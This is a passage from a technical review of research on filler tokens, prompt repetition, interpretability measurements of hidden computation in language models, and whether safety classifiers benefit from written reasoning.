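An instruction such as "double-check your assessment" also makes the prompt longer, and the extra tokens might help regardless of their meaning. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, which contain no information about the problem. Filler did not help language models from 2023. Several newer models solve more arithmetic problems with it when they have to answer immediately. Researchers have barely tested whether it improves judgements, such as deciding if a message is harmful.

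### Training models to use filler

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than without them. Lanham and colleagues had found the same when they replaced written reasoning with dots. Either transformers can't use filler at all, or these models had never learned to. To find out which, Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer (four layers, 34 million parameters) from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM.

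The input is a list of numbers such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the model has to decide whether any three add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. The last three do, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. One layer can compare pairs of numbers, but the task involves triples. If the prompt has a dot for every pair, the model can add one pair at each dot and use the next layer to check whether a third number completes the sum.

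On lists of 12 numbers, the model reached 100 percent accuracy with dots and 66 percent without them. The lower score is close to chance, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many passes through the data. The model could learn lists of six numbers with or without dots.

To learn to use the dots, the model needed a mix of training examples in which half contained dots and the other half wrote out the sum of every pair. When the researchers left out the written sums, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71 percent, the same as without dots. Written examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use the dots either. Most human reasoning has that form, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach the skill.

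Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had already tried a more general kind of training. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model to predict ordinary text with special "pause" tokens inserted at random places, equal to 10 percent of the sequence length. They then trained the model on each of nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before the answer. It beat a normally trained model on eight of them. The gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given passage, but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5 to 8.5 percent.

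When only the second stage of training included pauses, the gains were fewer and smaller, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. A normally trained model did no better with 10 or 50 periods added. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining biases a model toward quick computation, which keeps it from making full use of a delay.

### Counts and repeated questions in newer models

The experiment that described a count from 1 to 300 in different ways was part of Greenblatt's larger study, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). The study used the same ten-example format throughout, with either filler or more copies of the problem after the question. Models other than Claude did not accept the prefill "Answer:", so Greenblatt put that text at the end of the user's message, a weaker safeguard against written reasoning. The study used the 907 competition problems and generated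 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on whole numbers from −99 to 99.

| Model | Arithmetic, problem once | With a count to 100 | With ten copies of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
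| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

Opus 4.5 gained about as much from the count as from the copies. GPT-5.2 gained only from the copies, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gained from neither. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 15 points with the copies but lost 21 with the count, a loss Greenblatt doesn't explain. On the competition problems, however, a count to 300 raised its accuracy from 46.1 to 53.3 percent. A model can therefore benefit from filler on one set of problems and do much worse with it on another.

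Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain. Its score on the competition problems rose from 19.2 to 21.9 percent when the prompt repeated the question. Weaker models generally gained little or nothing, and repeating the question helped more reliably than adding filler.

Counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 46.8 to 56.5 percent, and counting to 1,000 did no better, at 55.5 percent. On the competition problems, dots and 300 words of lorem ipsum (Latin-like placeholder text) worked about as well for this model as counting did. The lorem ipsum result is the most relevant to instructions, because instructions also consist of words.

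These gains are much smaller than those from written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 percent of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, so filler closed about an eighth of the gap. Greenblatt also warns that both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and that the results would look the same if filler helped only with arithmetic.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found gains on a wider range of questions. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with five examples in each prompt. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. On systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 percent. In a task without arithmetic, the models had to recall a name, such as a state capital's, and give one of its letters. DeepSeek's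 accuracy rose from 61 to 70 percent and Kimi's from 69 to 75 percent, so filler can also help a model combine a recalled fact with a further step.

Filler had barely improved DeepSeek V3's performance on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, so a failure on one task does not show that a model cannot use filler. Brauer and colleagues also found that scrambled counts and alphabets helped less than ordered ones, by roughly ten points on the questions that added a number to a fact.

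### Different kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random characters. They used three tasks with 1,000 problems each: multiplying four-digit numbers, nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables that a piece of code sets. They also tested 13 models on the first two tasks, using a count to 100 as filler and ten examples. The table shows seven of these models.

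| Model | Arithmetic, without → with count | Multiplication, without → with count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
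| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The result for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic closely matches Greenblatt's. Across the study, Baherwani and colleagues report gains of up to 13 points. They also report a rise from 61.7 to 91.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but warn that it is probably inflated. That model does not accept prefills, and when told to produce a count, it wrote out reasoning in about 90 percent of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, which left mostly easier problems. Opus 4.5 shows the possible size of this bias. It scored 67.4 percent in a version of the test where 61 percent of outputs contained reasoning, but 57 to 58 percent in two versions where almost none did.

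The effect of a filler depended on whether the prompt included examples. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt had no examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. The fillers that helped most without examples tended to do worst with examples. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples, while all 17 raised it with ten, by an average of 2.1 points.

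Filler can also disrupt the answer format. With ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6 percent of the multiplication problems, but adding lists of animals, fruits or colors reduced that to almost zero. The model produced long outputs instead of short answers. A change in accuracy after adding filler may therefore have nothing to do with how well the model can calculate.

Training did not produce a lasting benefit from filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct products and letting it generate its own filler. The model got better at multiplication, but on a test of 10,000 problems it scored 73.6 percent with filler and 73.2 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Training it to imitate filler sequences from Opus 4.5 didn't help either.

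### A gain without access to the question

The most obvious explanation for these gains is that the model works on the problem at the filler positions, which would require information from the question to reach them. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by preventing the filler tokens from attending to anything before the filler, including the question. The position that produced the answer could still attend to both the question and the filler.

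On multiplication without examples, accuracy was 57.3 percent without filler, 60.9 percent with a count as filler, and 60.7 percent when the count's access to the question was blocked. In a separate run with a lower baseline, the figures were 41.8, 47.2 and 48.8 percent. The same count followed every problem, so with its access blocked it could not hold any work on a particular one, and something else must have produced the gain. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens change how the final position distributes its attention, or that the greater distance between question and answer matters.

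A related test used prompts with ten examples and random numbers as filler. Blocking only the filler's access to the final question left accuracy at 67.5 percent, compared with 67.0 percent unblocked and 63.9 percent without filler. Both tests used the same task and the same model, which gains only a few points from filler. They don't rule out that other models compute at the filler positions, and Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results at those positions in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

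The position of the filler mattered in both studies. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8 percent on multiplication without filler, 80.7 percent with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4 percent with the same words before it. On arithmetic, its score rose from 45.8 to 52.5 percent with the filler after the question and fell to 44.2 percent with it before. Brauer and colleagues likewise found no benefit from filler before the question. The theory of one-way attention predicts this pattern, but the distance between question and answer could also explain it, because filler before the question does not increase that distance.

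### Repetition and padding

A repeated prompt adds useful content as well as token positions. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* reports larger gains when the answer options came before the question, since without repetition the model processes the options before it has seen the question. The largest reported gain was on a task that listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, where a second copy of the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33 to 97.33 percent. Repetition might also help with moderation prompts that state the rule after the message, since the model otherwise processes the message before it has seen the rule.

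Padding with periods did not help in that study, but this is weak evidence about newer models. The tests took place in February and March 2025, and most of the models were older than those that later gained from filler. GPT-4o, one of the seven models, also gained nothing from filler in Greenblatt's tests.

*Replay Before You Reply* (2026) also reports that repeating the question helps more when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Repetition raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.09 points with direct-answer prompts and by 0.67 points with default prompts. But *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets, possibly because the supporting passages were not repeated, so the model could not process them again with the question in context.

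*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) tested the effect of repeating the instructions. A second copy raised the share of replies that passed an eight-part automatic check from 90.2 to 93.2 percent. Accuracy was 60.21 percent with either one copy or two, though of 2,100 combinations of model and question, 170 did better with two copies and 171 did better with one. The models wrote out their answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-token replies, but it shows that a stronger instruction can improve compliance and change many answers without making them more accurate overall.

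### Separating an instruction's meaning from its length

A deliberation instruction placed after the case could work partly as filler. The count to 100 in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments took about 200 tokens, so a count to 30 probably takes around 60, roughly the length of a detailed instruction of two or three sentences. A count to 30 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by almost ten points on arithmetic and about four on the competition problems. "Think twice" is much shorter, and none of these experiments shows a benefit from only a few extra tokens.

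To separate the effect of an instruction's meaning from the effect of its extra tokens, an experimenter needs a control with neutral text of the same length in the same place. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gets 80 percent of cases right without an instruction, 84 percent with one, and 83 percent with neutral text. The instruction's meaning then accounts for only one of the four added points. If accuracy with neutral text had stayed at 80 percent, the meaning would account for all four.

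A single neutral text is not enough as a control, because some fillers make the model perform worse. With Qwen3.5-397B, for example, almost any instruction would look excellent compared with a list of animals. The experimenter should therefore test several neutral texts, including ordinary sentences, as well as a condition with no added text. The number of examples in the prompt should also stay the same, since changing it can reverse the filler's effect.

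Another check is to move the instruction before the case, which keeps the wording but removes the added positions between the case and the answer. If the instruction works equally well in both places, those positions probably don't explain its effect. A difference would be harder to interpret, because an instruction placed before the case can also change how the model processes it.

Length probably doesn't explain the older results on fairness instructions. Tamkin and colleagues placed their legal warning after the description of the person, where it could have served as filler. But they tested Claude 2.0, and Claude 2 had shown no benefit from filler on question-answering and mathematics tests. Those tests measured accuracy rather than bias, so they don't rule out an effect of length. For Opus 4.5 and similar models, a comparison that didn't control for length would be much less convincing.

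### Filler in classification and other judgements

Greenblatt listed classification as future work, such as judging whether a piece of code is correct or whether it contains a backdoor. Neither Baherwani and colleagues nor Brauer and colleagues tested such judgements. All their tasks could be answered with a simple calculation or lookup.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, used a format closer to that of a one-token classifier. They gave models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC, a set of science questions, and compared the probabilities of the option letters right after "Answer:", so the models could not write out any reasoning. The prompts contained no solved examples. Just before "Answer:", they inserted spaces, line breaks, periods or other characters. The table shows MMLU accuracy with different numbers of spaces.

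| Model | No filler | 64 spaces | 256 spaces | 2,048 spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% | 43.9% | 43.7% | not reported |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% | 57.0% | 57.8% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 67.0% | 67.1% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 45.9% |

The largest gain with any filler was 12.4 points, in SmolLM2. Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most because they have less capacity. However, the second-smallest model did worse with spaces, and Greenblatt found that weaker models gained less. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of character and length, so part of it may be luck. For Qwen2.5 32B, the gain from spaces was at most 0.3 points, about the standard error of a single score on this test.

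Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo-2, a 13-billion-parameter model, throughout its training. Adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC for most of pretraining, but this loss disappeared near the end. During instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the line breaks raised accuracy by about one point at every stage they tested. The model had no special training with filler, so ordinary training can apparently produce a small benefit, contrary to what the earlier experiments suggested.

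The option letters complicate these results. If a model favors one letter when it can't work out the answer, as happened in Tang and colleagues' tests, filler tokens could raise its accuracy just by weakening that preference.

Baherwani and colleagues' code-counting task resembles a different part of moderation. The model has to find and count several items, as it would if a rule required at least three warning signs. All 17 fillers raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy when the prompt contained ten examples. Most of the other models had little to gain because they answered nearly all the questions correctly without filler. Many moderation questions may be just as easy for them, and filler would then help only with the difficult cases.

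A test of filler tokens on yes/no judgements would also have to measure discrimination and the decision threshold separately, because a row of dots might make the model more likely to output "yes" without improving discrimination.

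## Measurements inside the model

A model's answers alone can't show whether an instruction to deliberate made it work on the question or only changed how likely it is to answer yes. Researchers can look for the difference in the model's activations. If the model writes the same words with and without the instruction, reasoning in the output can't explain a change in the activations.

### How to find a concept in the activations

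Researchers can treat the activations at each layer and token position as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that correspond to 50 words, such as "aquariums", "bread" and "poetry", in several of Anthropic's Claude models. For "aquariums", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums." and recorded the activations *h* at the last token before the reply. The concept's direction *v* is what remains after subtracting the average for 100 other words:

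*v* = *h*(aquariums) − average of *h*(other words).

The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common, such as the fact that someone is asking for information. To measure how strongly the model represents aquariums at some other point, Lindsey took the cosine of the angle between the activations there and *v*:

cos θ = (*h* · *v*) / (|*h*| |*v*|).

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Lindsey also added such directions to the model's activations, and its replies often drifted to the matching concept. The directions therefore carry some of the intended meaning, though they may carry others too.

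### Copying a sentence while thinking of something else

Lindsey then asked each model to write a given sentence and nothing else, and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. In a second version, he told the model not to think about the word. Every model, from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.1, represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most models represented the word above the baseline even when told not to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. When the prompt only included a remark that the user often, or doesn't often, thinks about aquariums, the difference was much smaller or absent.

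The difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers. In Opus 4.1, the word's direction faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the next token. In the Claude 3 models, the direction was still present at the final layer.

A 2026 replication found the same difference in all 14 open models it covered, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with thinking mode off in the models that had one. The replication prefilled the sentence, so its text was identical under both instructions. The instruction barely affected copying. The Qwen and Gemma models gave the correct sentence a high probability in both conditions, except at the last token, where "think" often led them to predict a comma, which would continue the sentence.

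Attention already carries some information about earlier words to later positions. Lindsey suggests that "think about aquariums" may simply tag the word as important, so that attention carries more information about it. Models probably learned this from requests to talk about a topic. The replication supports this explanation over one in which the model monitors its own thoughts, since the effect appeared in models with fewer than a billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size. However, neither study traced the attention that would do the tagging.

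### Control over strength and timing

*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a post about a new benchmark, extends the copying task to 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Most of its measures use d′, which here describes how well the strength of a concept separates trials with an instruction from trials without one, not how well the model judges anything.

Nearly all the models represented a concept more strongly when told to think about it. Most could adjust the strength when the prompt asked for an intensity from 1 to 4, and many could limit the concept to the beginning, middle or end of the sentence. No model could limit it to a particular layer. "Don't think about bread" generally returned the concept to the strength it had with no instruction, but did not push it lower. The combined score, where 1 means perfect control, ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the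 oldest and smallest models, scored highest, so this kind of control does not seem to depend on general ability.

The researchers also replaced the copying with a harder task, factoring the derivative of a polynomial. The models still represented the extra concept, and their accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. Thinking about bread evidently interfered little with the task, though it could hardly have helped, since bread is unrelated to polynomials.

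A reader objected in the comments that the benchmark might not measure control. A model told to think about bread at intensity 4 must keep track of the task, and its activations may merely encode "extra topic: bread, requested strength: 4". An instruction not to think about bread would also require the model to keep some record of what to avoid, perhaps in a direction that the measurement misses. The researchers replied that representing the instruction was within the spirit of what they wanted to measure.

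On either interpretation, the instruction changes the activations, but a stronger representation of a word doesn't show that the model has worked through the problem. To decide whether a message is a threat, a model has to find the relevant details and combine them. That work might strengthen the direction for "threat", but so might the word "threat" in the instruction. If the word alone is responsible, it could push every message toward "yes", which would shift the threshold without making the model better at distinguishing threats from other messages.

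### Silent arithmetic on request

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether a model can calculate on request while writing something else. They developed the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, either immediately or later. It computes

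lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*)).

The matrix *J* describes how a small change at that layer affects the model's final activations at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out what the model could put into words in general, rather than what it is about to write in one particular text. The rest of the formula is the model's usual last step, in which norm rescales the numbers, *W* scores the tokens and softmax gives the probabilities.

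In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2. The researchers read the activations in the middle of the word "crookedly". The lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the next piece of "crookedly". The model had apparently calculated the square and then the difference, though neither appeared in its output.

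Over many trials with different expressions, the answer ranked first in the lens at some layer and position in a substantial share of cases when the prompt told the model to concentrate on the calculation. This almost never happened when the prompt didn't mention the calculation. Most of the effect came from the mention itself, since mentioning the target without any instruction worked nearly as well as an instruction to focus on it. Wording can still influence this hidden activity, because telling the model that the target was irrelevant reduced the target's presence.

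Two hidden tasks can also interfere with each other. When the model had only a calculation to do while copying, the answer to the calculation was among the top five words in the lens in 95 percent of trials. When the model also had to concentrate on a concept such as citrus fruits, the rate fell to 72 percent.

Silently counting the characters in each line of a text was harder. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top-ranked number was correct 14 to 56 percent of the time, depending on how the instruction described the task.

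### Hidden steps before a short answer

In the copying experiments, the model never had to use the result of its hidden calculation. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They then instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and to reply with a single character.

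Before the model replied, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although the prompt named both strategies. When the researchers swapped the directions for these words between the two versions, the answers flipped. The model had therefore represented a strategy internally and used it to choose a letter. Every version asked the model to consider its choice, so the experiment can't show whether that request was necessary.

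Models take similar steps without being asked to think. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, such replacements produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 reached 21 and then, in later layers, 42 before arriving at 49. This matches the theory that, within a single pass, each step that depends on an earlier one uses some of the model's layers.

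Not every task relies on these directions. When the researchers removed the ten strongest ones at each position across a range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative or whether a sentence was grammatical. But removing them across the widest range of layers reduced its accuracy on questions with an unstated step almost to zero. Accuracy on GSM8K fell much more when the model answered directly than when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the written steps served some of the same function as the directions.

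Many moderation questions resemble the classifications that were unaffected. If they also make little use of these directions, an instruction that works by adding content to the directions would help little. It might help more with a rule that depends on an inference, such as whom a nickname refers to. This is only a guess, because none of the researchers' 14 tasks was a moderation task.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the directions it identifies account for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the lens as an imperfect approximation of the space a model may use for such thoughts. The model may therefore be doing calculations that do not appear in the lens.

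### Naming a property and perceiving it

A question placed before a text can change how the model processes that text, including whether it internally names the information it uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model used this grammatical information with both of the questions they tested. When the question asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the question asked for the part of speech, "adjective" or a related word appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage.

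An instruction such as "Check whether the message names a target" might likewise make the model label a target as it reads, whereas "think twice" would not.

A label can also appear with little change in how the model represents the text. In another experiment, when the prompt asked the model to imagine that JavaScript code was written in Python, the word "python" became much stronger in the lens. The researchers also used a separate measure, with the lens directions removed, of whether the activations resembled those for real Python code. The instruction hardly affected this measure, whereas real Python code changed it considerably. Results were similar for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with shifts of three to six standard deviations for real examples and no more than about one for imagined ones.

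A prompt that asks for evidence of harm might likewise make the concept "harmful" more prominent without changing the model's underlying reading of the message. An experimenter could test this by applying both measures to a moderation prompt.

Training can produce more useful changes. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the directions for these words largely reversed the improvement. This fits Chiang and Lee's suggestion that a model rates texts differently when it expects to explain its rating. But the improvement in Gurnee and colleagues' model came from training, and a prompt instruction may not be enough to produce it.

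### Intermediate results at filler positions

Models can also spread a hidden calculation over several token positions. Brauer and colleagues examined what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute while processing dots or other filler. They mainly used the logit lens, an older and simpler method that applies the model's last step directly to the activations of an earlier layer.

One task was to add two numbers that the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With ten dots after the question, DeepSeek V3 represented the first number most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When it answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. Adding 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's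 accuracy on this task only slightly, from 21.1 to 24.1 percent.

To test whether the model's answer depended on the activations stored at the filler positions, the researchers copied them from one question to another that added the same number to a different fact. Before the change, the first question's answer ranked about 96th among the tokens the model might write in reply to the second. Afterward it ranked about 11th, and the model gave it as the answer in 13 percent of cases. The wording of the second question had not changed, so the copied activations must have carried information about the first.

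The location of the information mattered too. In the task with two facts, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where they had most often found the first number. This produced 93 percent of the effect of transplanting all the filler. The other 41 positions had little effect on their own.

Transplants also changed the model's answers to systems of equations, where it has to calculate the intermediate values from the prompt and cannot recall them from training. The answer changed in 34.7 percent of cases, but it became the other question's answer in only 6.4 percent. Most of the changes therefore disrupted the calculation without completing a new one. The transplants show that answers depend on the activations at filler positions, but they do not show that filler helps only through those activations. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped a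 little when it had no access to the question.

The researchers also compared filler with written reasoning on the equations. When DeepSeek V3 answered without either, the intermediate values appeared one after another in successive layers at the position that produced the answer. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus seemed to spread an ordinary single pass across more positions without adding depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task and does not prove that the two methods of calculation differ.

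The researchers used only dots, numbers and letters as filler. It is still unclear whether the tokens of "check your answer" could hold such results. The instruction would probably have to come after the question, because filler placed before the question did not help.

### Switching on a reasoning feature

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal signal that makes a model reason. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the features under a prompt that asked for an answer without explanations and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then strengthened one or a few of the features that differed most, only at the first step of the reply, while the prompt still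 asked for a direct answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average reply length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with strengthened features | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

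The replies became several times longer, so these were not answer-only results. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable first tokens were originally a dollar sign and numbers such as 16. Strengthening a single feature made "Let" the most probable. The intervention had made the model start explaining despite the request for a direct answer. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes a similar effect in Gemma-2-9B. Under a related intervention, the model consistently produced the word "First" and reached 58.68 percent on GSM8K.

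In Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary instructions "Think carefully before answering" and "Solve the problem carefully" also activated this feature, in some cases more strongly than the step-by-step prompt. But these prompts allowed the model to write before its answer. He and colleagues did not test whether the feature also becomes active when the same prompt limits the answer to a single token. If it does, a strict yes/no format would discard the token "Let" that the feature makes likely.

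The feature is also a poor indicator of reasoning quality. On 200 GSM8K problems, its activation was higher with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one, but under both prompts it had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct. He and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode. Suppressing 25 such features in Qwen3-4B lowered its accuracy with written reasoning from 61.1 to 12.1 percent, although its replies remained just as long. Those features evidently matter for good written reasoning, but that does not mean they can replace it.

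*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test in which strengthening three supposed reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B did not improve accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent. On competition mathematics, one feature made no difference and the other two lowered accuracy. He and colleagues tested different features at a different layer, so the results need not conflict.

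He and colleagues did get some short answers when they tested a simpler method for comparison. They took the average difference between the activations at the last prompt token under the step-by-step and direct prompts, multiplied it by ten, and added it to the activations at the start of a direct answer. This difference is roughly what an instruction to reason adds at that layer. On GSM8K, adding it made Llama 3.1 8B write longer replies, but on logic puzzles about the order of three objects, replies stayed as short as before in all three models they tested.

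| Model | Accuracy on the puzzles, direct | With the added difference | Average length of both replies, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 56.0% | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 83.6% | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6% | 59.6% | 5 |

Llama's gain was 13 of the 250 puzzles and could be due to chance. One of the other two models gained one puzzle, and the other gained none. The added difference came from math problems and affected only one layer, so a difference taken from the puzzles might have helped more.

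## Safety classifiers trained with and without written reasoning

Written reasoning adds little on most tasks outside mathematics and logic. If moderation is one of those tasks, an answer-only format lowers a safety classifier's accuracy only slightly, so an instruction to deliberate can recover little. Researchers have tested this by training classifiers on the same examples with and without written reasoning. The reasoning makes little difference on familiar kinds of harm, but helps more when the model has to apply a policy it did not see in training.

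Most of these studies report F1. This score combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 depends on both discrimination and the decision threshold, so a change in F1 can come from either. In the earlier example, a new prompt changed only the threshold, and d′ stayed at about 2. The share of harmful cases caught rose from 84 to 93 percent, and the share of harmless cases flagged rose from 16 to 31 percent. If half of all cases are harmful, this change lowers F1 from 84 to 83. If one case in ten is harmful, it lowers F1 from 51 to 39.

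### Removing the reasoning from the training data

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports the most controlled comparison. It uses the training data of GuardReasoner, a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Each of the 127,465 examples has a label and a written explanation. Na trained two models on the full examples, then trained the same two again on the labels alone, keeping the examples, optimizer and schedule the same. The tests covered harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

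| Base model | F1 with reasoning | F1 with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |

Each score is an average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.4, so the two Llama results are practically equal. The large loss in T5 may occur because a model always continues a correct explanation during training but has to continue its own in use, where its mistakes can accumulate. Na therefore treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

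Na also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that reads text in both directions and generates none. It scored 82.90, against 82.05 for the published GuardReasoner-1B and 82.50 for GuardReasoner-3B. The models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as reasoning, so the comparison shows only that a small classifier without reasoning can be good enough. Na concludes that reasoning does not help at three billion parameters either, but the study has no label-only version of the 3B model.

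The Llama comparison has limits too. A model with about one billion parameters may be too small to reason usefully about a difficult case, and one pass through the data may not be enough to teach it how. The benchmarks may also be too easy for reasoning to help, as Na acknowledges. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B even when limited to the 512 tokens it could read of each case. These models also learned what counts as harmful from more than 100,000 examples. A general-purpose model with a moderation prompt has only the prompt and its general training, so it might benefit more from reasoning.

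### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

Na argues that the reasoning makes so little difference because the model's verdict is set before the reasoning is written. Na found that sampling new reasoning for the same case changed the final verdict on only 5.08 percent of inputs. Na also trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from the model's activations just before the model stated it, then applied that classifier to activations from earlier in the reasoning. The average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

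Stable verdicts are weak evidence for this explanation. A model that adds two numbers in writing may also get the same sum every time, because the written steps reliably lead to it. The activations are better evidence, but their averages can be equal even when individual cases change, because the changes can cancel out. And 5 percent of verdicts is not negligible when most differences in F1 between these classifiers are smaller than that.

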